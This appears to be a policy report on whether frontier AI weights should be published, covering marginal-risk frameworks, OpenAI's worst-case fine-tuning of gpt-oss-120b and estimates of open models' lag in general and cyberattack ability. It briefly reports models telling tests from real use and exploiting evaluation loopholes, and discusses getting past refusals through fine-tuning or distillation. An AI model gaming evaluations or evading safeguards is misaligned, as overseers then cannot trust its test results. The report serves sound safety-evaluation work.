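Masnick also complains that mandatory testing tends to become box-ticking that only the largest companies can afford. Amodei responded to this kind of criticism on X in August, writing that Anthropic tries to make proposals that slow the leading companies and help smaller ones. California's frontier AI law, which Anthropic supported, exempts companies below a $500 million threshold. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, adds that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its regulations. The exemptions are a fair answer for small developers, but they don't help a company like Moonshot, whose open models are close to the frontier and would face the strictest tests.

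### Commercial self-interest

Cheap open models threaten Anthropic's profits. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, accuses the company of using fear of AI for regulatory capture. Masnick finds it "awfully convenient" that the company's warnings also justify limits on cheaper alternatives.

The incentive is a reason to discount some of Anthropic's evidence. The company tests how much its own models would help someone make a biological weapon, and cites the results when it argues for regulation. Independent testers should repeat those tests.

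But self-interest does not explain Anthropic's position well. OpenAI and Google have much the same incentive, and both signed the letter. A ban on Chinese models would have protected Anthropic most directly, but Amodei argued against one while officials were considering it. He had also published the same fears six months before Kimi K3 appeared. This does not rule out self-interest, since opposing an unpopular ban carries little risk and a crackdown on distillation would still help the company commercially. Artzi, a Cornell professor who also works at Google DeepMind, sees self-interest on every side of the debate but calls the safety and security reasons "not invalid".

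### Theft and misuse of closed models

The letter's signatories object that closed models "can be breached, misused, or fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect". July's break-in at Hugging Face supports their objection. Theft of a model's weights would be worse, because the developer would lose control of the stolen copy as completely as if it had published the weights. Amodei's June proposals therefore include strong security standards for model weights and regular attempts by testers to break in.

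Publishing a model's weights gives them to everyone, however, whereas a thief may have good reasons to keep stolen weights private. Safeguards against misuse also don't have to be perfect to be useful. Artzi concedes that trained refusals aren't foolproof, but compares having them to locking a pistol in a cabinet instead of leaving it on the table. People harmed by a closed model also have somebody to hold responsible. Hugging Face could turn to OpenAI, which, as Kahn reports, paused parts of its training for two weeks and tightened its controls.

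The weakness of keeping a model closed is that the developer can ban only the users it catches misusing it, and outsiders can't easily check how many it misses. If the developer has poor security or careless monitoring, keeping the model closed protects the public much less than it might seem to, though publishing it would remove even that protection.

### Developers in other countries

Restraint by American companies doesn't bind Chinese ones. Sacks argues that a testing agency would create long queues and handicap the United States against China, which "will not adopt the same constraints". After Fable's withdrawal, the Chinese developer Z.ai filled a gap by launching GLM-5.2, and its shares rose 33 per cent, according to The Next Web.

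If a Chinese company publishes a model six months after an American company withheld an equally capable one, the withholding has delayed public access to that capability by six months. In cybersecurity that delay could be very valuable, because defenders can use the withheld model to find and repair flaws before attackers have a similar one. In biology, where preparing a defence may take years, six months helps much less. The objection is therefore strongest in biology, the field that worries Amodei most.

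Kahn answers that China might join a testing scheme. He notes that China already has stricter rules than the United States on labelling AI-generated content, so its government isn't opposed to regulating AI. But requiring labels is much easier than stopping a national champion from publishing its best model. Until China joins, withholding models can delay a dangerous open release but not prevent it. That is still no reason for an American company to publish a dangerous model first, because doing so would give up that delay.

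### Disagreements about facts and about risk

Several premises of the case for withholding are empirical. Testers can measure how much a model helps an unskilled attacker, though they can't measure how many people would try an attack. Researchers can estimate how far open models lag closed ones, which determines how long withholding a model delays wider access to similar capabilities. Nobody will know whether governments can enforce testing rules abroad or stop distillation until governments try.

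People who agree on all of this could still disagree about release. Masnick thinks Americans have usually been right to let a technology proceed and deal with its harms as they arise. Amodei would give up a lot now to avoid a small chance of millions of deaths. Masnick's approach has a decent record with products that their makers could repair or recall, but that record is weak evidence for how it would work with a model whose first serious misuse might start a pandemic.

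Sacks and Amodei also fear different concentrations of power. Sacks says that Amodei considers frontier AI "too powerful to distribute", while he himself considers it "too powerful to centralize". Amodei replies that open weights only shift power towards whoever owns the most chips, and he counts AI companies, including his own, among the actors to fear. Two people might agree, for example, that open release adds a one-in-a-thousand chance of a catastrophic attack, and that withholding adds a one-in-ten chance of a few firms gaining lasting control over the economy. They could still make opposite choices if they disagree about how much worse the attack would be.

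## The case for deciding model by model

Some researchers think that models differ too much for there to be one useful answer to whether capable models should be open. They would test each model before release and use the results to decide how its developer should distribute it. A model that couldn't help anyone do serious harm would go on Hugging Face, and one that could help design a pathogen would stay on its developer's servers. People on both sides of the July dispute accept some version of this. Amodei, for instance, wants to use tests to determine whether an open model carries extra risk. The two sides still have to agree on what to measure and how bad a result must be to stop a release.

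### Marginal risk

Most proposals of this kind rely on marginal risk, the risk that a release adds beyond what existing models and other tools already make possible. A model that explains how a virus spreads adds little risk if a library book explains it equally well. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) is the standard statement of the idea. *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023), published two months earlier, called marginal risk the "critical question" and found little evidence about it.

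The 2024 method adapts threat modelling from computer security, and has six steps:

1. Name the threat, including who would carry it out, how, and with what resources.
2. Estimate the existing risk, meaning how much of this harm would occur without open models.
3. List the existing defences, such as spam filters or criminal laws.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk despite those defences.
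5. Work out how easily defenders could deal with the addition, perhaps by using the same models.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues applied the steps to two threats and reached opposite conclusions. One was automated searching for software flaws. Attackers had used tools for this for years, but so had defenders, and many companies pay outsiders to report flaws. The researchers knew of no criminals who had successfully used an open model this way. They also doubted that closed developers could reliably tell a criminal's search from a security researcher's. They judged the added risk low.

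The other threat was sexual images of real people made without their consent, and here open image models added considerable risk. People had long made such images with Photoshop, but users could fine-tune an open model to depict a particular person, after which even a novice could produce the images. There were already real victims. Because the models ran on ordinary phones and laptops, nobody could stop them from spreading, although platforms could remove the images and the fine-tuned models.

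The conclusion about cybersecurity is out of date as of 2026. The researchers explicitly assumed that defenders would keep their better access to the best tools, and that improving models would not greatly change the balance between attack and defence. OpenAI's "Critical" rating for Astra is a good reason to check both assumptions again.

Kapoor and colleagues also applied the steps to seven published studies of misuse and found six incomplete. Some research had shown, for example, that open language models could give accurate information about pandemic pathogens, but the same information was available on the internet. AI Snake Oil's *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, a plain-language account by the same researchers, calls one MIT study a "cautionary tale" because it didn't compare the model's information with what was already online. An incomplete study may still be right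 about the danger, but it can't show on its own that open models increase it.

The method doesn't determine whether a developer should publish a model. Kapoor and colleagues point out that it provides no way to weigh the added risk against the benefits of release, leaves out the downsides of keeping a model closed, and can't cover risks nobody has thought of.

### From a test result to a form of release

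Two later proposals try to connect test results to decisions. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), written for the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, proposes a tiered scheme. Developers would test models against specific threats, and most models would remain free to download. If a frontier model exceeded a safety threshold but had clear scientific value, its developer could let only vetted researchers download it, much as UK Biobank gives approved scientists access to its medical data. The developer could also offer a sandbox, a sealed environment where people experiment with the model without getting the weights. If no form of release was safe, the developer would withhold the model.

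Government AI safety institutes would lead the work on thresholds and test methods, with help from specialists in fields such as biosecurity. Özcan and colleagues give no thresholds of their own.

Vetted downloads are the weakest tier, as the leak of Meta's first Llama model showed. Özcan and colleagues would hold recipients to security standards, but one leak turns a restricted release into an open one. This tier therefore suits models whose full release would be regrettable rather than catastrophic. A sandbox avoids this problem but gives up most of what people want from open weights, including the ability to run the model on their own machines.

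The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, from November 2026, is more detailed. Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, developed it with Z.ai, which makes the open-weight GLM models and so has a commercial stake in open release. Tse and colleagues want developers to test what a model can do after hostile modification as well as in its original form, and to compare it with existing tools and closed models. The developer then considers where people will use the model, who might misuse it, what it would enable them to do, and how well society could cope. The result puts the model in one of three zones:

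- **Green:** The remaining risk is broadly acceptable, even from modified versions. The developer publishes the weights with documentation.
- **Yellow:** The risk is tolerable only with extra measures. The developer releases the model in stages, restricts it to vetted users, or offers an API while it evaluates whether to publish the weights.
- **Red:** The model crosses a "red line", for example in biological weapons or cyberattack. The developer suspends or postpones the release.

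Tse and colleagues would set these limits at a lower level of capability for open models than for closed ones, because a closed developer can catch some misuse after release. They would also base the amount of scrutiny on how an open model compares with the best closed models. One that surpassed them would get the most intensive testing and an outside audit, one at about the same level would go through standardised tests, and one well below them would need only a simplified evaluation.

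Z.ai's GLM-5.3 is their example of a staged release. In August 2026 the company, citing the risk of misuse, let vetted security partners evaluate the model first. It then widened access and opened the API, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. Staging gives defenders a head start and lets the developer stop the release if a partner finds something alarming. If a published model later turns out to belong in the red zone, the developer has to rely on hosting platforms and others to limit the damage.

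### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss-120b

OpenAI made a decision of this kind in August 2025, before publishing gpt-oss-120b, the larger of its two open-weight models. It first checked whether the model reached "High", the level below the "Critical" rating that Astra later received. In biology, a High model could give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the model did not reach High in its original form. The company then asked whether attackers could modify the model to reach High, and whether publishing it would significantly advance the biological capabilities of open models.

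OpenAI's researchers modified gpt-oss-120b to make it as capable as they could in biology and cyberattack, then tested the results. They were simulating an attacker who had technical skill and a large budget but could not build such a model from scratch. They did not release the modified versions.

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) compared these versions with o3, a closed OpenAI model. o3 was a useful baseline because OpenAI had rated it below High, while it treated its newer ChatGPT Agent as High in biology. On OpenAI's biology tests, the modified model beat o3 by one point on one test and did worse on all the others. On four tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, the two were about equal on average. In cybersecurity, the modified model scored below o3, and neither could complete any of five simulated network attacks unaided.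 OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High in either field, even after modification.

The open models in the comparison were DeepSeek's R1-0528, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 Thinking. On most of the biology tests, at least one of them came close to the modified gpt-oss-120b. OpenAI had not modified the other models, so the comparison probably overstated how much its own model added.

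Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss-120b might add a little to the biological capabilities already available but would not significantly advance them, and OpenAI published the weights. They warned that the results were noisy, with margins of error of several points on some tests. Most of the tests were harmless stand-ins for the steps where an attacker would be likely to get stuck. The evidence supports the claim that the model was roughly as dangerous as those people could already download, but it is weaker evidence of how dangerous any of these models was.

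### How much risk to accept

OpenAI had a written threshold, and its model fell below it. The choice is harder when a model is near the threshold or when people disagree about where the threshold should be.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with advisers from more than 30 countries, says the benefits of open weights may outweigh the added risk for models "not capable enough to be dangerous", though even this depends on how much risk decision-makers will tolerate. It leaves open what to do about a model that is dangerous but also very useful. Tse and colleagues cite the report's judgement about open weights but omit the condition about dangerous capability. The omission matters because their framework covers frontier models, which are the least likely to meet that condition.

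Experts also disagree about the level of danger. Özcan and colleagues compare reports on AI and biological weapons from the US National Academies and the research organisation RAND. Both organisations found that AI could not yet create a biological threat without considerable human expertise. But the National Academies concentrated on specialised design tools, while RAND concentrated on language models and thought the problem much more urgent. Officials would set quite different thresholds depending on which report they read. A fixed number, such as the EU AI Act's threshold of training compute, is easier to apply but is only a rough guide to danger.

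Tests also leave a lot of doubt. David Krueger, a machine-learning professor, told Canadian members of parliament that current tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe (cited in Zhang, 2026, *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*). In February 2026, even after extensive testing, Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 might help moderately funded state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction.

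When the tests are inconclusive, the decision depends on who has the burden of proof. Özcan and colleagues would open a model only if there is credible evidence that its risks can be managed, so they would hold back a model with inconclusive results. Someone who wants evidence of marginal risk before restricting anything would release it. Amodei and Masnick disagree in much the same way. Testing each model settles the clear cases, which may be the majority, but the most disputed models are unlikely to be among them.

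Zhang thinks testers could at least remove some of the confusion by describing the attacker they have in mind before they begin, since a model that adds nothing to what a state laboratory can do might help a novice a lot. The description would have six headings: technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Medical researchers commit to an analysis plan before a trial for similar reasons. Describing attackers this way would make it easier to compare developers' results, though it wouldn't settle how much risk to accept.

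### A baseline that rises with each release

A more serious objection is that marginal risk depends on what is already available, and each open release adds to that. For example, if a regulator allowed any model that raised the existing risk by no more than 5 per cent, 20 releases could each pass and together raise the risk to about 2.7 times its starting level (1.05^20).

While OpenAI was testing gpt-oss-120b, other companies released models that made it a smaller addition to what was already available. OpenAI at first compared it mainly with DeepSeek's R1-0528, and SecureBio found that a modified version of gpt-oss-120b generally performed better than R1-0528 on biological tasks. After Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out, OpenAI added them to the comparison and found that gpt-oss-120b no longer stood out.

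OpenAI was right that withholding a model prevents very little harm if attackers can already download a similar one, such as Kimi K2. But every developer can reason this way, and the total risk can keep growing even if each is right about its own release.

Wallace and colleagues recognise the problem and advise developers to consider absolute risk as well as marginal risk. Tse and colleagues want developers to review periodically whether the cumulative trend calls for a different threshold. Their red lines also help, because they don't depend on what rivals have published. But their rule for scrutiny has the same weakness as marginal risk. As the closed frontier advances, a model "well below" it can be more capable than the frontier models of two years earlier and still get only the simplified evaluation.

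The baseline doesn't have to include every earlier open model. Kapoor and colleagues allow for other baselines, including hypothetical ones, such as offering the same model only through an API. A regulator could also compare each new model with what was available on a fixed date, to show the accumulation. An absolute limit would stop the accumulation, but only if all the leading developers complied.

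### Tests that go out of date

Users keep finding better ways to use a model after it is published. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they may have underestimated what gpt-oss-120b could do even when they tested it, because their tools were fairly simple. Bengio and colleagues add that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so tests before release may miss a dangerous ability.

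Tse and colleagues reply that developers should retest a model whenever they materially change its training data, training methods, design, tools or form of release. This would stop a developer from relying on an old result for a new version. Retesting helps less with improvements that outsiders make to a published model, though it could still warn defenders and help the developer decide about its next model.

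The better protection is a margin of safety at the time of release, which is one reason Tse and colleagues set lower limits for open models. Nobody knows how large the margin should be, because it depends on future inventions. Wallace and colleagues expected even small open models might eventually reach High, and thought safe releases would then probably require new methods, such as safeguards that resist modification.

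### Developers who grade themselves

OpenAI chose the tests for gpt-oss-120b, carried out most of them, and decided what the results meant. A few days before the release, Özcan and colleagues wrote that the company's plan to test the model could set a valuable precedent, but objected that the process was voluntary and followed a private standard with no outside oversight.

OpenAI did seek outside advice on its methods from SecureBio, the testing organisation METR and the researcher Daniel Kang, who made 22 recommendations. OpenAI acted on 11 of them, including nine of the 12 that the reviewers had marked as highly urgent, and published its reasons for rejecting the other three urgent ones. For example, one reviewer wanted to drop a test of laboratory troubleshooting because it covered the real risk imperfectly, but OpenAI kept it because removing it would have left a major gap. Many developers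 are less open. According to Özcan and colleagues, Meta published no assessment of Llama 4 against its own safety framework when it released the model. But OpenAI was free to reject its reviewers' advice.

Self-assessment also lets the least cautious developer set the standard for everyone. In 2025 Anthropic warned that its closed model Claude Opus 4 might help people develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Özcan and colleagues point out that DeepSeek's updated R1, which anyone could download, scored higher than Opus 4 on a set of general benchmarks. They concede that those benchmarks didn't measure the abilities that worried Anthropic, so R1 may have been less dangerous. Without common tests, outsiders had no good way to compare the two models' risks.

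Outsiders can repeat a developer's tests once the weights are published, but that is too late to stop the release, so Bengio and colleagues suggest giving auditors full access beforehand. Özcan and colleagues want safety institutes in different countries to agree on common standards, but they acknowledge that the institutes have different priorities and that the American institute's future direction was uncertain. Auditors and shared standards would make it harder for a developer to overlook a bad result, but the developer could still publish the weights unless a government was willing to stop it.

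## How far open models lag closed ones

Open models' lag behind closed ones is the time between a closed model first reaching some level of ability and an open-weight model matching it. Most estimates from 2026 fall between three and eight months. Testers disagree about which abilities to measure and what counts as catching up, so the same open model can be two months behind on one set of tests and eight behind on another.

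### Lag in months and distance in points

The lag between open and closed models can be short even when the difference in ability is large, if closed models are improving fast. Suppose the best closed model scores 90 on a test until January, when a new one scores 100. In June an open model scores 95. It is five months behind, because closed models passed that level in January, and 5 points below the best closed model. If a new closed model scores 120 in July, the difference grows to 25 points, but the lag grows only to six months.

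The lag also depends on when it is measured. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) calculates it for the main open releases since 2024, using a general index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. When Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, the model matched Claude Fable 5.1, which was then 64 days old. By 3 December nobody had published a better open model, so the lag had risen to 93 days. An average over every day of the year will therefore be longer than one taken only on release days.

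### Epoch AI's method and results

Epoch AI combines scores from many benchmarks, the standard tests for AI models, into one number called the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). To estimate the lag in 2026, its researchers took every day from 1 January to 28 May and did the following:

1. Find the open-weight model with the highest ECI score available that day.
2. List the models that had held the overall record at each earlier date.
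3. Draw a random sample from all the benchmark results, allowing repeats, and recalculate every model's ECI score from it. Do this many times.
4. Count the open model as having caught up with an earlier record holder if it scores higher in at least 5 per cent of the samples.
5. Find the last date on which the record holder was a model that the open one had caught up with. The time since then is the lag for that day.

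The average lag was four months. The 5 per cent test is lenient, because an open model that loses 19 comparisons out of 20 still counts as level. When Epoch required the open model's best estimate to be higher than the closed model's, the average rose to six months. The average gap was 8 points (90 per cent confidence interval: 7 to 11), about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

Kimi K2.6, for example, which Moonshot released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6. That put it ahead of GPT-5, which had scored 150.0 the previous August, but behind Gemini 3 Pro, which came out on 18 November 2025 and scored 153.5. Closed models had therefore passed K2.6's level at least five months earlier. (Under the lenient test, K2.6 might count as level with Gemini 3 Pro, which would shorten its lag.) The highest closed score on 20 April was GPT-5.4 Pro's 157.7, about 6 points above K2.6. Three days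 later OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 159.4, increasing the distance to nearly 8 points and the lag by three days.

In October 2025 Epoch had reported an average lag of three months for the period since January 2023. The change from three months to four is weak evidence that open models fell further behind, because the earlier estimate was more precisely 3.5 months, with a confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3. Epoch also averaged the earlier estimate over levels of capability rather than over days. The lag has varied widely. Open models took about 14 months to catch up with GPT-4, but in the summer of 2024 Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was level with the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, until OpenAI released o1-mini that September.

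### Whether the lag is shrinking

Raschka's figures for release day don't show a steady trend. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when Meta published it, DeepSeek-R1 was 130, Kimi K3 was 95 and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 175 days behind when its weights came out on 1 December.

Others who use Artificial Analysis's scores do find that the lag has shrunk. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) puts it at 9.8 months for DeepSeek V3 in December 2024, 2.2 months for DeepSeek V4 Pro, and 3.4 months for GLM-5.2 in June 2026. But the early lags are unreliable because Artificial Analysis built the current version of its index from today's hardest tests, and old models score very low on them.

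*A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, 2026) got the date in its title by extending the declining line on the same index to zero. Dborin didn't believe the prediction and repeated the calculation separately for 18 benchmarks. The average lag across them was just under five months and had barely changed. On 3 December, Raschka found the best open model 93 days behind.

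Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares models by the length of the tasks they can complete, measured in the time a human would need. Using data from the testing organisation METR, Mozilla estimates that open models lag by about 4.4 months, so closed models can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long. It also finds that this length doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both rates continued, open models would overtake closed ones in about 11 months, though this extrapolation is only about as trustworthy as Dborin's.

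The gap may open and close in cycles. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, divide the history of language models into three eras, in which progress came first from making models larger, then from training them to reason, and then from training them to work as agents. In each era, a closed developer jumped ahead and open developers then worked out how to copy the advance. With each new era, open developers took half as long as before to match the first closed model. That trend has only three points, and the analysts chose the benchmarks partly by personal taste. Other evidence fits the cycle better than the halving. Open models caught up in 2024, then fell behind again when o1 came out. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* found that no open model had matched o1 after 11 months on a set of deliberately odd machine-learning tasks.

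If the gap does move in cycles, a small one may only mean that a closed developer hasn't made its next jump yet. Mozilla put the ECI gap at 5 points on 1 September 2026. In October, *The Epoch Brief* gave Claude Fable 5.1's score as 166 (Mantell and Stewart, 2026), and the following month it reported a record 174 for Fable 5.2 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026). The record rose by less than 8 points, because Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra were already ahead of Fable 5.1 in October.

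### The lag in cyberattack

Open models may lag closed ones by a different amount in dangerous abilities than in general ones. The best evidence concerns hacking, which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested since 2023. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro with earlier closed models.

AISI gave each model 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking into a website, with five attempts at each. The easiest needed only a technical background, and the hardest would normally need a specialist with more than ten years' experience. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. V4-Pro did about as well as Opus 4.5, which was five months older. From the same result, Import AI (2026), a newsletter by the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark,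 ranks V4-Pro lower, between Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. GPT-5 was more than eight months older than V4-Pro.

AISI also tested whether the models could carry out a whole attack. Its simulated company network, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines. Taking it over requires 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model had ten attempts. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older. It kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI treats this as weaker evidence than the short tasks, because it has fewer such networks and can't tell whether a model stalled for lack of hacking skill or because it lost track of a long plan.

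AISI concluded from both tests that open models lagged closed ones by 4 to 7 months in cyberattack capability. Its internal tests had found a lag of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. AISI warned that the 4 to 7 month estimate doesn't predict whether open models will soon match the large jumps that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

The open models were also much cheaper. On tasks that both models solved every time, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task, compared with $6.12 for GLM-5.2. Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, compared with $0.28 for V4-Pro. A full-length attempt at the network attack cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. These figures use the developers' list prices, but AISI ran the open models through other hosts, so its actual costs may have differed. The models' safeguards barely hindered the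 testing. V4-Pro sometimes refused a task, and the testers asked again.

Kimi K3 came out too late for that study. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested it together before Moonshot released the weights. In one test they gave models 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code, and measured how far each model got towards a working attack. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives K3 32 per cent and GLM-5.2 24 per cent. The leading American models averaged 76 per cent, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. K3 never reached the highest level, running any code the attacker likes on the target, which the leading models reached on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

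K3 did better on The Last Ones but was still far behind the newest closed models. It reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. It finished the attack once in ten attempts, while the two best closed models had finished it six and seven times. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* similarly reports that K3 could sustain a long attack and recover from failed approaches, which GLM-5.2 usually couldn't, but had no verified successes on the hardest set of challenges.

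Z.ai's GLM-5.3 soon narrowed part of that gap. Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) found that the model could build complete working attacks on its own, an ability Anthropic's researchers had first seen in Mythos Preview about five months earlier. Anthropic has a commercial interest in that comparison, and the two models may not be equally good at building such attacks. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used an Epoch index made only of cybersecurity tests. GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model and scored where closed models had been 6 to 7 months before. That lag is at the upper end of AISI's July range, but the tests are different, so it doesn't show that the lag grew again.

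### Why the estimates differ

GLM-5.2 came out on 16 June 2026, and several groups tested it. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers general ability as well as hacking.

| Tester | What was tested | Closed model at about the same level | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| yaroslavvb | General index from Artificial Analysis | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| CAISI | Cybersecurity | Claude Opus 4.6 | about 4 months |
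| AISI | 70 short hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | about 4 months |
| CAISI | General ability, including a private software test | GPT-5.2 | about 6 months |
| AISI | 32-step network attack | Claude Opus 4.5 | nearly 7 months |

Some claims suggest an even shorter lag. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding between Claude Opus 4.7's and Opus 4.8's, which implies a lag of two months or less. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that two security companies, Graphistry and Semgrep, found GLM-5.2 on par with leading American models in their own tests.

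Estimates of the gap differ partly because developers can train for tests they have seen. DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro level with models about two months older, but CAISI found it level with GPT-5, which was about eight months older. CAISI had chosen its tests in advance and included some that were not public. On one private test, which involves rewriting a program in a different programming language, V4 Pro scored 44 per cent, Opus 4.6 scored 60 and GPT-5.5 scored 78. Their scores on a well-known public programming test were much closer, at 74, 79 and 81 per cent. Epoch has also seen open models do relatively worse on private tests, and suspects that their developers work harder to raise public scores.

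But secrecy doesn't explain everything, because V4 Pro also did badly on CAISI's hacking test, which is public, scoring 32 per cent to GPT-5.5's 71. Every leading model now scores above 90 per cent on several of the tests where V4 Pro nearly matched closed models, such as school mathematics contests, so these tests can't show how far ahead the best model is.

CAISI's method for combining tests reduces this problem. It treats models as students and tasks as exam questions, and estimates an ability θ for each model and a difficulty δ for each task. The chance that a model solves a task is

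p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

Solving a hard task therefore raises a model's estimated ability more clearly than solving one that every model can do. CAISI reports the result on a scale where 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten. V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 14 times as high. On a task that V4 Pro solved half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 per cent of the time. CAISI gave equal weight to hacking, software, science, mathematics and abstract reasoning, and a different weighting would give a different lag.

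The lag also depends on the task. AISI found a longer lag on its network attack test than on short tasks. Epoch found that open models were about seven months behind at working out from photographs how to assemble IKEA furniture. A company may notice no gap when it uses a model to draft letters, but a large one when it needs an agent to work alone for hours.

Testers also differ in how much they do to bring out a model's abilities. Lyptus Research found that GPT-5.3 Codex could complete hacking tasks that would take a human about 3.1 hours when allowed two million tokens, and tasks of 10.5 hours when allowed ten million (The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*). Lyptus put open models 5.7 months behind closed ones. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on mathematics with a prompt supplied by Z.ai, and the scores were 5 to 10 per cent lower without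 it. AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open models, and thinks it slightly underestimated them as a result.

Finally, nobody outside a company can measure a model that the company keeps to itself. Epoch and Raschka compare open models with closed ones that the public can use. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners at first, and it scored 80 per cent on CAISI's private programming test, compared with 61 per cent for Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had released publicly. Counting models that the public can't use would lengthen the lag. These models are irrelevant to a customer choosing between products, but they matter to a government that wants to know how long it has before a new ability spreads.

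Epoch says its estimate of four months may be too short, citing private tests and unreleased models. The actual lag is therefore more likely to be longer than four months than shorter.

### Why open models are only months behind

Part of the lag is a business decision. If Anthropic published the weights of Fable 5.2, open models would catch up that day. The companies with the best models mostly sell access to them, and those that publish weights mostly started out behind. This helps explain why Amazon's Ergo was about three months further behind than Kimi K3.1 Pro in December, even though American companies have far more computing power than Chinese ones.

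A shortage of computing power still holds the Chinese developers back. Since 2022, about 72 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, according to Bogaart and colleagues. A developer with fewer chips can't train as large a model or run as many experiments. But matching an existing model takes much less computing than building it first. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with 5.8 × 10^24 arithmetic operations and that xAI trained Grok 4 with 5 × 10^26, about 86 times as many. K2.5 came out six months after Grok 4 and scored slightly higher on ECI. Epoch calls its figure for Grok 4 speculative, but even if it were ten times too high, K2.5 would have needed only about 12 per cent as many operations as Grok 4.

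Later developers can use what earlier ones have learned. OpenAI's o1 showed that training a model to reason in steps worked, so other developers knew what to aim for. DeepSeek published R1 four months after o1's first preview. Cloutier and colleagues think rivals will eventually work out every important advance this way, and that distillation will speed them up.

Distillation's contribution is disputed. Graphistry's researchers suggested that GLM-5.2 might be an illegal distillation of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and Z.ai did not respond when Axios asked about it. White House adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Fable to build K3 and of having access to Nvidia's GB300 chips, which are under American export controls. If both allegations are true, K3's success is partly due to computing power that Moonshot was not supposed to have, which makes it harder to tell how much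 distillation added.

According to The Decoder, K3's uneven results support Kratsios's accusation. K3 was close to the leading American models on general tests but far behind in hacking. Anthropic's safeguards block requests for advanced attacks, so a developer that collected Claude's answers would get many examples of ordinary programming but very few of hacking. A model trained on those answers would show the same uneven results that AISI and CAISI found.

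This is suggestive, but other explanations fit equally well. Moonshot may have put less effort into hacking than into the programming its customers pay for. GLM-5.3's results also complicate the theory, because Z.ai's model learned to build complete attacks only months after closed models did. Unless Z.ai got around Claude's safeguards, it must have taught the skill without the answers Claude refuses to give. Masnick also doubts that Moonshot had access to Fable for long enough for the theory to hold.

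Better evidence would come from a developer publishing its training data, or from training the same model with and without a stronger model's answers. Without either, nobody can say how many months distillation takes off the lag. Distillation does seem to set a minimum lag, because a developer can't copy a model's answers before that model exists.

### Models that fit on a home computer

The lag of models much smaller than Kimi K3 matters most to someone who wants to keep private documents on a laptop or desktop. Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer gaming graphics card matched the frontier's performance within a year.

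Epoch's scores from 2026 fit that estimate. Qwen 3.5 Flash, the hosted version of a model with 35 billion weights, scored 144.9 in February 2026. OpenAI's o3 had scored 147.3 the previous April, so this small model was at least ten months behind. At four bits, or half a byte, per weight, a model of that size takes up about 17.5 gigabytes, which fits on a high-end gaming card. This compression usually reduces accuracy slightly, so the version people run at home may be slightly further behind than the hosted one.

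A home user therefore waits perhaps twice as long as a company that can afford a cluster of accelerators. A model that matches last year's frontier is probably good enough for summarising letters or searching old files, but it is a poor substitute for someone who needs an agent to work unsupervised on a large program, because that ability has improved so much within the year.

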